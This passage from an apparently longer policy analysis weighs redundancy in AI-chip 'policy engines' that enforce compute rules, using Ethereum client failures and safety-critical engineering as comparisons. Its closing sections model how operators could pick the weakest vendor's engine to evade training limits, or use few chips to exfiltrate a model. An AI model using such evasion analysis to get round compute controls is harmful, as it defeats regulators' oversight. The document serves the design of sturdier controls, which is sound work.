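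Separate services would confine an outage to one vendor's chips. They might not protect against stolen signing keys, because every vendor's chips would still have to accept new rulesets approved by the same authorities. Requiring several approvers would stop an attacker who has only one stolen key, but the approvers may all keep their keys on the same kind of hardware. If five approvers in 2017 had generated 2,048-bit keys on devices with Infineon's faulty library, an attacker could have broken all five for $100,000 to $200,000. To avoid this, the approvers would have needed security hardware from different suppliers as well as different political interests.

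## Ethereum, a network that runs several implementations on purpose

Ethereum is a public network whose members keep a shared ledger of payments and small programs. It is designed to run on several clients, which are programs that different teams write from one specification. The operators of the network's computers choose which clients to run. Several teams publish detailed reports when their client fails. These reports show how independently written programs fail in a large fleet in daily use, which the experiments with students and coding agents could not show.

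### Why one third and two thirds matter

Each computer on the network, or node, runs two clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client coordinates with other nodes to determine which blocks of transactions belong on the ledger. Validators decide this by voting. To run a validator, an operator deposits Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), as a stake, and votes count in proportion to stake.

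Validators vote once per epoch, a period of about six and a half minutes. A checkpoint becomes "justified" when validators holding two thirds of the stake vote for it. If the next epoch's vote also reaches two thirds, the earlier checkpoint becomes final, and the clients treat everything before it as permanent. Finality normally takes about 13 minutes, according to CoinDesk (2025).

If a client with 30% of the stake crashes, the other validators still have 70%, so blocks keep becoming final. If the client has 40%, the others have only 60% and finality stops. A client that accepts an invalid block can do more harm than one that crashes, because its validators then vote for the wrong version of the ledger.

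| Stake running the faulty client | If the client crashes | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | Finality continues | The correct chain still becomes final |
| Between one and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither chain can become final |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid chain can become final |

Validators who have helped to finalise an invalid chain cannot simply move to the correct one, because Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by "slashing", which destroys part of a validator's stake. *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that the penalty grows with the number of offenders and can take a validator's whole 32 ETH if two thirds of validators are at fault. The guide recommends that no client's share of validators reach a third.

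If finality merely stops, the network can recover by itself. After four epochs, it starts reducing the stake of validators who are not voting, at a rate that rises over time. The active validators' share of the stake grows until it reaches two thirds.

### Four failures that stayed in one client

On 6 January 2024, about 70% of the nodes running Besu, an execution client, stopped. An unusual transaction had made them save a wrong record of the ledger's earlier state. According to the post-mortem by Hyperledger, the open-source project behind Besu, the developers already knew of the problem. Similar transactions had stopped some of their test nodes on 18 December, and they had announced a repair on 30 December. But their main test replayed old blocks through a different part of the code from the one live nodes use, so it didn't reveal that the repair had failed. Besu had less than a third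 of the network, and finality continued.

Two weeks later, on 21 January, several versions of another execution client, Nethermind, began rejecting blocks. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that the fault took 8% of validators offline and that Nethermind's developers fixed it within four hours. Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* (2024) records that participation, the share of validators casting votes, fell to about 91% and then returned to around 99%.

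Nodes running Reth stalled in September 2025 after miscalculating the ledger summary that they use to check new blocks. The Block's *Bug in Paradigm’s Reth client briefly disrupts multiple Ethereum nodes* (2025) put Reth at 5.4% of execution clients. The Reth team's post-mortem dates the first alert to the evening of 1 September, US Eastern time, and a workaround to about nine hours later. The corrected version came out on 8 September, according to EthStaker's *Reth Stalled on Block* (2025).

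The largest of the four failures hit Prysm, a consensus client, on 4 December 2025, the day after a major upgrade. Prysm nodes were receiving votes from nodes that had fallen behind, and they rebuilt an earlier state of the ledger to check each vote. Some Prysm nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once. *Mainnet postmortems*, from Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing and that validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Operators fixed the problem with a setting already in the software, so they did not have to install anything. Participation passed 95% again about four and a half hours after the failure began.

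Prysm's failure cut participation from about 97% to 77%, a drop roughly equal to Prysm's share of nodes, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary*. Offchain Labs gives a low of 75%. The drop from Nethermind's failure also matched its share. Both results fit the fleet formula for a fault that stays within one implementation. Offchain Labs says client diversity prevented any noticeable effect on Ethereum's users, and that the same fault in a client with more than a third of the network would have temporarily halted finality.

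The faulty Prysm code had run for a month on test networks, where developers try out new versions, but the fault did not show up there because triggering it required a large network with many validators out of step. A regulator that tested a new engine on a few hundred chips could miss a similar fault, such as one that appears only when thousands of chips exchange counts.

In 2026 developers also fixed flaws that could have caused outages. On 27 July, Besu's developers released fixes for weaknesses that an outside security firm had found, and they withheld the technical details until 14 August (Faridi, 2026, *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*). The Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to find a flaw in gossipsub, the protocol that carries messages between nodes. The flaw could have let an attacker crash validators remotely, according to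 BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk*. Developers patched a consensus client that could have rejected valid signatures around the next upgrade. COINTURK's *Ethereum istemcisinde Gloas çatalını etkileyen açık için yama yayımlandı* reports that nobody had yet confirmed whether other clients had a similar flaw.

### Two clients that failed on the same votes

Ethereum's main network lost finality for four epochs on 11 May 2023 and for nine on 12 May. Nodes were again receiving valid votes for old blocks. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* describes how Prysm and another consensus client, Teku, both used up their computing resources rebuilding old states to check those votes. Prysm had only a third of the network, but participation fell as low as 30.7%.

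Lighthouse, a third consensus client, kept running because it discarded the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers had chosen to process them so that their client could pick the right chain if the network ever split into many versions. They concluded afterwards that Lighthouse's approach was better this time but would have caused trouble in a real split. Neither approach was plainly a mistake, and having both in use helped the network recover without intervention. Prysm's developers then changed how their client checked such votes, but a later code change caused the similar failure of December 2025.

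Of these five failures on the main network, four affected only one client and one affected at least two. That ratio is not a usable estimate of correlation, because five cases are very few and a fault in a client with 1% of the network may never get a published post-mortem.

### Holesky, February 2025

The worst shared failure happened on Holesky, a test network whose currency has no real value. On 24 February 2025, Holesky adopted an upgrade called Pectra, which changed how nodes learn about new validators. Execution clients now had to read validators' deposits from the deposit contract, a program on the ledger, so each client needed the contract's address.

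That address differs from one Ethereum network to another, but the specification gave only the main network's, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*. Three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky, while Erigon and Reth had the correct one. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* explains that some of the misconfigured clients had the main network's address and others had a zero. As a result, none of the three looked for deposits in the right place.

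A deposit then split the network. Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted a block that handled the deposit wrongly, while Erigon and Reth rejected it. Developers found the cause within an hour, according to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, but most validators were already voting for the invalid chain.

ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* shows how close the invalid chain came to being final. By 22:44 UTC, 49 minutes after the upgrade, it had 65% of the stake. It then became justified with 71%, so a second vote of that size would have made it final. The Lighthouse team switched off its validators to prevent this. ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, switched off its own at 23:24. All of ChainSafe's validators had been running Geth. An unrelated fault in Lodestar had kept another 5 to 6% of the stake offline, and ChainSafe thinks this may have helped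 stop the chain from becoming final.

The teams corrected the address quickly, but the network took two weeks to recover. Consensus clients follow the chain with the most votes and ignore blocks that do not build on a justified checkpoint, so nodes kept returning to the invalid chain even with corrected software. The Lighthouse team had to add a command that made nodes reject the specific invalid block. Validators who had voted for the invalid chain risked slashing if they switched to the valid one. Three days after the split, the valid chain had only about 10% of the stake, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*.

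The delay caused further faults. Clients delete old data when blocks become final, so without finality the data piled up. Storage on Lighthouse nodes grew from roughly 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte in some cases, and nodes running several clients ran out of memory. Finality returned on 10 March (CryptoSlate, *Holesky testnet revival bolsters Ethereum’s Pectra upgrade mission*). The exiting validators would have needed about another year to leave, so the developers launched a replacement test network (Beiko, 2025, *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*).

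Diversity helped the developers see the fault, since two clients rejected the block that the others had accepted. But the three faulty clients had most of the stake, so diversity did not limit the damage. For policy engines, the slow recovery matters as much as the shared mistake. If an engine's counter had missed operations for a month, fixing the code would not correct the total already stored on the chip. Auditors would need another record of the missing operations, and might not have one.

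A second shared fault appeared on 5 March, when another test network, Sepolia, adopted the same upgrade. Sepolia's deposit contract produced an extra message with each deposit. Geth required 576 bytes of deposit data and reported an error when it received 32. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, Van der Wijden (2025) connects the fault to the logic in the shared specification. Many execution clients could no longer include transactions, so the network produced many empty blocks until operators installed a fix about six and a half hours later. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) said the main network could not have had this problem, because its deposit contract is configured differently.

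After Holesky, the Besu team advised that a client should not rely on default values and should fail early if a setting is missing. The same practice would suit a policy engine, which could reject a ruleset with a missing value and keep applying the previous ruleset instead of filling in a default.

### Client shares and what moves them

Ethereum's execution clients are much more evenly spread than they were in early 2024. In January 2024, Geth ran on 84% of validators, according to Blockworks, so a fault in Geth could have finalised an invalid chain on the main network. By June 2026, Geth was on 39.5% of execution nodes, Nethermind on 27.2%, Reth on 14.6% and Besu on 11.5%, according to Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*. Ethereum's effective number of engines, counted in execution clients, rose from about 1.4 to about 3.7, compared with 2.1 for today's accelerator designers.

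The consensus clients are less balanced. Lighthouse ran on 54.7% of consensus nodes in June 2026 and Prysm on 21.3%, which gives an effective number of clients of about 2.8. Ethernodes counts nodes, but the thresholds depend on stake, and one node can serve many validators. If stake is distributed similarly, though, a crash in either Geth or Lighthouse could halt finality.

One client's failure may sometimes make the network less evenly split between clients. Offchain Labs suggested that Lighthouse's share had risen above 56% after Prysm's outage in December 2025, but a reader commenting on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* thought that validators had hardly switched. If chip customers did leave an unreliable brand for the market leader, the failure of one policy engine would make the fleet more dependent on the leader's engine.

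Ethereum's penalties give operators a financial reason to choose a less popular client. An operator loses some rewards if its client fails alone, but can lose much more if most of the network fails at the same time. Geth still reached an 84% share, perhaps because the danger seemed remote. After the Nethermind outage drew attention to the danger, 6% of node operators changed their execution client within a week, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*.

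Public commitments also helped. In early 2024, the companies that run validators for Lido, a service that pools many people's stakes, began publishing plans to use Geth less. By the end of 2025, Geth's share among them was 37%, about half its level four years earlier.

Buyers of accelerators have no comparable incentive. A company faces no extra penalty when its chips stop along with everyone else's, and it may even suffer less commercially than if its rivals' chips had kept running. A regulator that wanted a more even mix of engines would have to create the incentive itself.

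### Shared tests and the work of maintaining many clients

Ethereum's teams share test networks and a test system called Hive. After Besu failed in January 2024, its developers planned to add test cases to Hive. Before the Holesky incident, the teams had no shared check that compared their clients' settings. Afterwards, Ethereum Foundation reviewers compared the contract addresses in each execution client by hand. Developers also proposed a single configuration format for all the clients, and the Besu team wanted a shared configuration. Sharing the settings themselves would prevent one team from overlooking an address, but a wrong address in the shared file would reach every client.

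Maintaining this many clients takes a lot of work. Beiko's list of releases for a single upgrade on the replacement network has eleven programs, five for execution and six for consensus. In an Ethereum Foundation guide for auditors, Lighthouse's developers explain that they had to translate parts of the specification into their design several times because it changed while they were working. During the Holesky failure, the Besu team ran its client with five consensus clients and found maintaining the five configurations time-consuming, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*.

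Some operators choose to take on the same burden. *Six months of ethrex in production*, by LambdaClass, which develops a newer execution client, quotes one company that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients.

With several policy engines, every vendor would similarly have to implement each change to the specification. A regulator would have to wait for the slowest vendor or let that vendor's chips run for a while without the new rule.

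### How far the comparison with accelerators holds

Ethereum's clients have to agree on every result, which creates a type of failure that a single client would avoid. If all of Holesky's nodes had run Geth, they would all have had the wrong address and the network would have mishandled deposits, but it would not have split or lost finality. Policy engines on separate chips do not have to agree, so they would mostly avoid this problem. If one vendor's engine failed on 40% of the world's accelerators, the other 60% could keep running, with no threshold at which the whole fleet stopped. The exception would be a training run spread over several vendors' chips, whose engines would have to agree on a combined count.

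The need for agreement also makes faults visible. An Ethereum client that gives a different answer from the others soon ends up on a separate chain, and its operators notice. Two policy engines on different chips would normally judge different workloads, so a false permit by one would not conflict with anything the other did. Getting the same warning would require running differential tests on the two engines.

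The teams behind Ethereum's clients also help one another. Nethermind's developers helped trace the block that had stopped Besu, and several teams shared working nodes during the Holesky recovery. They could do this because the clients are open source and everyone wanted the same network to survive. Competing chip vendors might cooperate less, and vendors in rival states might cooperate even less.

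The largest practical difference between Ethereum and AI chips is how easily an operator can switch away from a faulty implementation. During the Nethermind outage, EthStaker's *Nethermind validators offline* (2024) told operators they could get back online by switching to another execution client. After the December 2025 upgrade, one operator replaced half of its troubled Nethermind nodes with Geth, and the new nodes caught up with the network in about six hours, according to *Fusaka Fork Downtime*. The owner of an accelerator that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer would have to wait for a repair or find other chips, unless the manufacturer had approved a second engine for the same chip.

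## Running more than one engine on a single vendor's chips

As long as one vendor supplies more than half of the world's AI computing power, a defect in that vendor's engine can stop most of that computing power, no matter which engines other vendors use. Reducing that risk would require a second engine on the dominant vendor's chips. The vendor could run two or more engines that check each other inside each device, add a small spare that takes over when the main engine fails, or put different engines on different chips.

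### Two or three processors in one device

In Aarne and Petrie's design for rival blocs, everything passes through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the integration to be somewhat complicated and do not work out the details.

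Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the outputs on the device. With three processors, the device could follow the majority instead of locking. They liken this to lock-step, a technique that safety-critical electronics use to tolerate hardware faults.

Because the three processors run the same engine, comparing their outputs would expose a backdoor in one of them, but a mistake in the engine would produce three matching wrong answers. Catching software faults would take a separately written engine on each processor. The device would then have to compare only the engines' verdicts, not everything the processors send out, because two correct engines might word a log entry differently or sign a certificate with different keys.

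Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, redundancy raises the security overhead from 5% to 10%. At those figures, developers might accept one guarantee processor to satisfy an ordinary regulation, but a second would need stronger political backing.

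Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several processors may make it easier to sabotage a chip through a single compromised processor. If every mismatch locks the device, each manufacturer has a veto, and a bloc could stop its rival's chips by making its own processor disagree. A majority vote among three processors removes the veto. If there are only two blocs, however, one of them would have to supply two of the three processors and would control the vote, unless both trusted a neutral supplier. But Aarne and Petrie proposed redundancy for blocs that struggle to find anything they both trust.

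### How voting rules change the two error rates

Let a be the probability that an engine permits a workload that the rules forbid, and b the probability that it blocks one that they allow. If engines make mistakes independently, the error rates depend on the voting rule as follows:

- If both engines must permit a workload, a false permit happens only when both are wrong, with probability a². A false block happens when at least one is wrong, with probability 1 − (1 − b)², or about 2b.
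- If permission from either engine is enough, the results are reversed. The false permit rate is about 2a and the false block rate is b².
- If two of three engines must agree, an error needs at least two wrong engines. There are three possible pairs, so the rates are about 3a² and 3b².

The table shows false permits per million forbidden workloads and false blocks per million allowed ones under these rules, with a = b = 0.001. In the last two columns, a tenth of each engine's errors come from a shared fault that makes every engine wrong at once.

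| Rule | False permits, independent | False blocks, independent | False permits, a tenth shared | False blocks, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both must permit | 1 | 1,999 | 101 | 1,899 |
| Either may permit | 1,999 | 1 | 1,899 | 101 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 | 102 | 102 |

A device that locks on any mismatch follows the "both must permit" rule. This rule would suit a regulator mainly worried about a secret training run. But it almost doubles the rate of false blocks, so a regulator worried about a fleet-wide outage would be better off with a single engine. Accepting either engine's permission reduces false blocks but increases false permits. Only the vote among three engines reduces both kinds of error.

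Shared faults limit all of these gains, just as shared parts limit the gain from adding engines across a fleet. When both engines must permit, shared faults cause 100 of the 101 false permits per million, so requiring ten engines to agree would reduce the total only to 100. In the 2026 experiment with coding agents, a second program failed on 15% of the cases where the first failed. If the engines' errors coincided that often, two engines would be wrong together about 150 times per million.

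The circuit that counts the votes can also fail. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds components. A voting circuit that gave the wrong result 100 times per million would cancel as much of the benefit as the shared fault in the table.

### When two correct engines disagree

These calculations assume that engines without faults always agree. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nobody can guarantee this when programs make decisions by comparing numbers calculated with limited precision. In an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, programs that performed equivalent calculations in different orders got slightly different answers, which made sound programs look faulty. Knight and Leveson supplied their comparison function to prevent this.

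Rounding could make two policy engines disagree when they add up operations. In the usual 64-bit format for numbers with a fractional part, neighbouring values near 10²⁶ are about 17 billion apart, so the computer has to round most sums of that size. Two engines that add the same subtotals in different orders can therefore get different totals. If one total falls just below the threshold and the other just above it, one engine will return "run" and the other "stop", even though neither programmer made a mistake.

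Counting in whole numbers avoids the rounding, as long as the engines allow enough digits, but it does not help if they estimate the total from different measurements. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent sources, such as performance counters and power consumption, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. But two such estimates might easily differ by 1%. If a developer ended a run at 99.5% of the threshold to avoid needing a licence, an engine whose estimate was 1% too high would put the run at about 100.5% and stop it. Developers have good reason to finish just below a threshold, so these cases would be more common in practice than in tests on random workloads.

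Clocks cause a similar problem. If two processors' clocks are a second apart, the engines will disagree for a second each time a licence begins or expires. A device that locked at the first mismatch could lock every time its owner renewed a licence.

The engines could exchange their totals before deciding. Three engines could each compare the middle total with the threshold, so that all made the same comparison and one very wrong total had little effect. Two engines could use the higher total, which would favour false blocks over false permits. Either method makes the engines somewhat less independent, because an error in the exchange would affect every engine.

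### Aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors

Engineers have used paired programs in safety systems for decades. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two programs on separate microprocessors to control its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. The system continuously compared the programs' outputs. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a preset delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. A similar tolerance and delay would suit comparisons of two policy engines' operation totals and clocks, but a tolerance can't be applied to their decisions to run or stop, because there is no value between the two.

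Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. Both the aircraft and the railway had a safe response to any disagreement, so neither system had to determine which program was right.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed rules. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells staff how to review common-cause failures, in which one hidden design defect disables several redundant parts of a digital system. Such a defect can stop a safety function from working when needed, which corresponds to a false permit, or trigger it for no reason, which corresponds to a false block. The guidance warns that a partial failure can be worse than a complete one. If emergency cooling starts only partly but the display shows that it started fully, operators may take longer to correct the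 problem than if cooling had not started at all.

The guidance does not always require a second implementation. A plant can use diverse parts within the system, but each must be able to perform the safety function alone, and they must not share a power supply, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them all. Two policy engines on one guarantee processor would have difficulty meeting that standard. If the system is simple enough, the plant can instead test every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. It can also propose another safeguard, such as a watchdog timer, which is a separate device that puts the equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. The NRC requires a separate means of protection only when the failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and the plant has not shown that other measures are adequate.

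The policy became more flexible after Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the NRC's commissioners to let plants use risk assessments to justify having no second automatic system. The commissioners approved an amended version in May 2023. Under a later proposal, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), the regulations would require common-cause failures to be addressed but treat the standard's list of methods as guidance. In November 2026 the NRC sought comments on draft changes meant to encourage digital upgrades, including to the systems that shut reactors down, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026).

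An AI chip regulator could take the same approach by requiring each vendor to show what happens if a single defect affects every copy of its engine, and letting the vendor choose between a second engine, exhaustive testing of a simpler one and some other safeguard. The NRC's staff think traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a common-cause failure is, so they focus on its consequences. Focusing on consequences would suit policy engines too, since nobody has measured how often they fail together.

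### Whether a stopped chip is safe

A red signal is a good response to a disagreement because a stationary train is usually safe. Stopping an AI chip prevents it from breaking the rules, but the harm to users depends on what the chip was doing. A developer who regularly saves copies of a model in training can resume from the last copy and lose only time, but a hospital that relies on a model running on the chip may have no substitute ready.

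A disagreement in Gothenburg turned signals red in one area, but a ruleset that made two engines disagree could lock every chip that runs both. If all of the dominant vendor's chips ran that pair, most of the world's AI computing power would stop at once.

The A310 is a closer comparison, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Disconnecting the flaps was acceptable only because the crew had another way to fly. Reactors also need protection after they shut down, and the NRC counts removing heat from the core as a critical safety function. A chip that locks when its engines disagree would similarly need a way to keep essential work going.

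### A simple fallback engine

A small fallback engine, written by a different team, could apply a few fixed rules when the main engine crashes. A watchdog timer that did not depend on the main engine's software could hand control to the fallback if no verdict arrived in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance allows a backup to perform a different function from the failed system, as long as it is good enough for the job and unlikely to fail for the same reason.

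The fallback might, for example, let chips work for two weeks in isolated groups of up to 64. That would keep many existing AI services running. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, a group would complete fewer than 8 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than 1% of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The limits would have to be tight because an operator might crash the main engine on purpose to get the fallback's rules.

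A fallback can help even if it is much less reliable than the main engine. Suppose the main engine crashes on 0.1% of updates and the fallback fails 1% of the times a chip needs it. If the failures are independent, the chips stop completely on 10 updates per million instead of 1,000. If a tenth of the main engine's crashes have a cause that also disables the fallback, they stop on about 109. Designers could keep shared causes rare by storing the fallback's rules permanently on the device, so that a malformed ruleset could not crash both engines.

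The fallback is also small enough to test completely. If it depended on 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer could quickly check all 1,048,576 combinations. Even a 100-byte licence file has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents, far too many to test. The NRC also asks for tests of every sequence of inputs, so the fallback should store as little as possible about earlier inputs.

A false permit would not trigger the watchdog, because the main engine would appear to be working normally. A fallback that ran all the time could still check for signs of trouble. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking other figures against power measurements, which are difficult to falsify without physical changes. If a chip drew nearly full power for a month while the main engine recorded very few operations, the fallback could alert an auditor. This rough check would miss a small undercount, but it could catch a counter that omitted an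 entire number format.

### Two engines across one vendor's fleet

The dominant vendor could also install one engine on half of its chips and a separately written engine on the other half. With the shipment shares for the second quarter of 2026, this would raise the effective number of engines from about 2.1 to at least 3.6 if the engines failed independently. If their failures were as correlated as in the earlier example of three engines and a few hard updates, the effective number would rise from about 1.6 to 2.0.

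With two engines on the dominant vendor's chips, no engine would run on more than about 31% of capacity. The world would lose most of its capacity only if at least two of the three largest engines (the vendor's pair and Google's) failed together. If each failed on 1% of updates, this would happen on 0.03% of updates with independent failures and about 0.7% with the hard updates from the example, compared with 1% when a single engine runs on all of the vendor's chips. Even the modest drop from 1% to 0.7% assumes that the vendor's two engines differ as much as engines from separate companies. Two teams in one company might share code, tests and habits, so commissioning the second engine from outside would be safer.

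The vendor must also decide which chips run which engine. If all of a customer's chips ran the same one, a failure would leave half of the vendor's customers with no working accelerators. Mixing the engines within a cluster would make large training runs less reliable, because these runs often need all their chips at once and so would stop whenever either engine failed, as under the "both must permit" rule. The vendor would probably do best to use one engine throughout each cluster and give large customers clusters of both kinds. A customer with only one cluster would still depend on one engine.

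If the vendor approved both engines for every chip, operators could switch when one failed, as Ethereum operators did during the Nethermind outage. Secure Boot would accept either engine because the vendor would have signed both, but Rollback Protection could block the switch. If installing version 12 of one engine raised the stored version number to 12, the chip would reject version 9 of the other, so each engine would need its own stored number. Both engines would also have to read the same record of operations, or a run's count could reset to zero when the operator switched. An operator who could switch freely could pick whichever engine allowed more, so the regulator might allow a change only after confirming a failure.

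### Automatic diversification

Writing a second engine is expensive, but a compiler can produce thousands of variants of an existing one, applying the automated diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended to the US Air Force. Two variants could run side by side on one device. An attack that relied on the memory layout of one would probably crash the other or make it return a different verdict, and the device would detect the mismatch.

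Petrie and Aarne mention a hardware version that uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A manufacturer that wanted to hide a malicious circuit in an ordinary processor would know where each function sits. On an FPGA, engineers could arrange the same logic differently on different devices, so the manufacturer could not easily predict which part to attack. Petrie and Aarne say this would make many hidden malicious circuits impractical.

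Variants of one engine would share its logic errors, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal those errors. In the voting table, such errors belong entirely to the shared part, so running two variants would not reduce them.

Diversification also complicates attestation. If every chip had its own variant, the verifier would need a separate expected measurement for each one. The device could avoid this by measuring a standard copy of the engine and then rearranging it when loading it into memory. Auditors would have one file to inspect, but they would also have to check the program that rearranges it, where a mistake could affect every chip.

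## Deliberate evasion and the weakest engine

A leap-day bug stops whichever chips run the faulty engine, and their owners can't choose which ones fail. Evasion is different because the operator picks the chips. A company that wants to train a large model without a licence can look for the brand whose engine is easiest to defeat. Extra engines limit the damage from an accident, but they also give this company more engines to choose from.

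### Four chances instead of one

Suppose each engine has a 10% chance in any year of containing a hole, meaning a defect that lets an operator get false permits at will. If all vendors share one engine, the whole fleet has a 10% chance of being exposed. If four independent engines each run on a quarter of the fleet, the chance that all four have holes is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

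The expected exposed share of the fleet is 10% in both cases, just as the expected loss from accidents did not depend on the number of engines. That average holds for operators who chose their chips for reasons unrelated to evasion. But if would-be evaders can find out which brand is exposed and move to it freely, the expected share of their computing on exposed chips rises from 10% to 34%. Bringing it back to 10% would require a yearly risk of 2.6% for each of the four engines.

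Few operators could move that freely, because they would have to discover the hole, obtain enough chips of the right brand and adapt their software. A large order from an unlikely customer might also attract attention. The true figure would therefore be between 10% and 34%.

Correlation between engines weakens the protection against outages but makes this problem milder. Suppose the code that all four engines share has a 5% chance of containing a hole, and the rest of each engine's 10% risk comes from its own code. The chance that at least one brand is exposed falls to 23.5%, while the chance that all are exposed rises to 5%.

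### How much unguarded compute a rule can tolerate

Whether four engines are better than one depends on how much of the fleet must be exposed before the rule fails. The table gives the yearly chance of failure for four engines with equal shares.

| The rule fails if the exposed share is | One shared engine | Four independent engines | Four engines, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more | 10% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
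| Half or more | 10% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Three quarters or more | 10% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| The whole fleet | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Four separate engines are safer than a shared one if the rule still works after one brand's engine is defeated; otherwise, the shared engine is safer.

Many plausible rules are of the fragile kind. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each H100-equivalent sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the operator needs about 11,600 H100-equivalents. Huawei, the smallest of the five designers in the shipment figures for late 2025, shipped more than ten times that many in one quarter. A hole in any one of the five designers' engines could therefore let an operator break a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

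A limit of 10²⁸ operations would be much harder to break using a small vendor's chips. The run would need about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which is roughly nine quarters of Huawei's shipments at that rate but only 40% of what NVIDIA ships in one quarter. Most of the risk to such a rule would come from the largest vendors' engines, and more small vendors would add very little.

Other violations need far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie note that an operator could break rules on fine-tuning or deployment with a few compromised chips, although doing so on a large scale would take more. Copying a powerful model out of the guarded system might take only one. In that case the chips' owner may be the victim, and it can limit its exposure by choosing which chips to use. With the numbers above, a developer that keeps its model on one brand has a 10% risk of relying on an exposed engine, compared with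 34% for one that spreads the model over all four brands.

Aarne and Petrie are fairly relaxed about small amounts of unguarded compute. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and they expect some chips to escape any registry. Better algorithms will let people with little compute train more capable models over time, but Aarne and Petrie argue that the same advances also help those with the most compute, who can use their stronger models for defence. If so, a rule about the most advanced models could still work even if a minor brand's engine were vulnerable. They concede that even a little compute might be a serious threat, in which case a vulnerable engine would be unacceptable in any brand.

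### What security researchers have found about diversity

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show that the value of extra copies depends on the attack. Their example is the Internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates web addresses. A fire or a hardware fault is very unlikely to disable all 13 at once, and physically attacking every site takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if the servers share a software flaw, an attacker who can break into one needs little extra effort to break into them all. And if corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the whole set, each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

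An operator choosing among brands is in the position of that last attacker. Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics shows why a good pair of defences on one device can be a poor pair across a fleet. They consider two programs for detecting break-ins that watch the same network, A and B, which miss an attack with probabilities Q_A and Q_B. As with two development methods, the chance that both miss an attack is Q_A × Q_B plus the covariance, Cov, so the two best detectors may be a worse pair than two with complementary weaknesses. For an operator who needs only one of two engines to fail, the relevant quantity is:

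Probability that at least one fails = Q_A + Q_B − Q_A × Q_B − Cov

The covariance now has the opposite sign. Engines with complementary weaknesses work well when both must permit a workload on the same chip, but on separate chips they increase the chance that an attack will work somewhere. *N-Variant Systems* describes the first arrangement, with several variants of a program running together. If the variants share no exploitable weakness, they can block entire classes of attack.

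Littlewood and Strigini also recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack, because attackers choose which types to use. A regulator that certified engines on their average test score could miss a weakness to the one type of attack that an operator would use. Littlewood and Strigini defend probabilities as a way to reason consistently about deliberate attacks, but they think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The 10% in these examples is an assumption with no data behind it.

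Diversity can protect a device against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) studies a motor controller that receives encrypted readings over three channels and follows the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a reading but only one to spy on the readings. Suppose each encryption product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows about. If all three channels use the same product, each attack has a 10% chance of success. With three independent products, the chance of forgery falls to 2.8% and the chance of spying rises to 27.1%. Gashi and colleagues still find different implementations generally desirable for highly critical uses of this controller, where a forged reading could cause an accident. A fleet of chips with different policy engines has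 no majority vote, so an evader, like the spy, needs to break only one.

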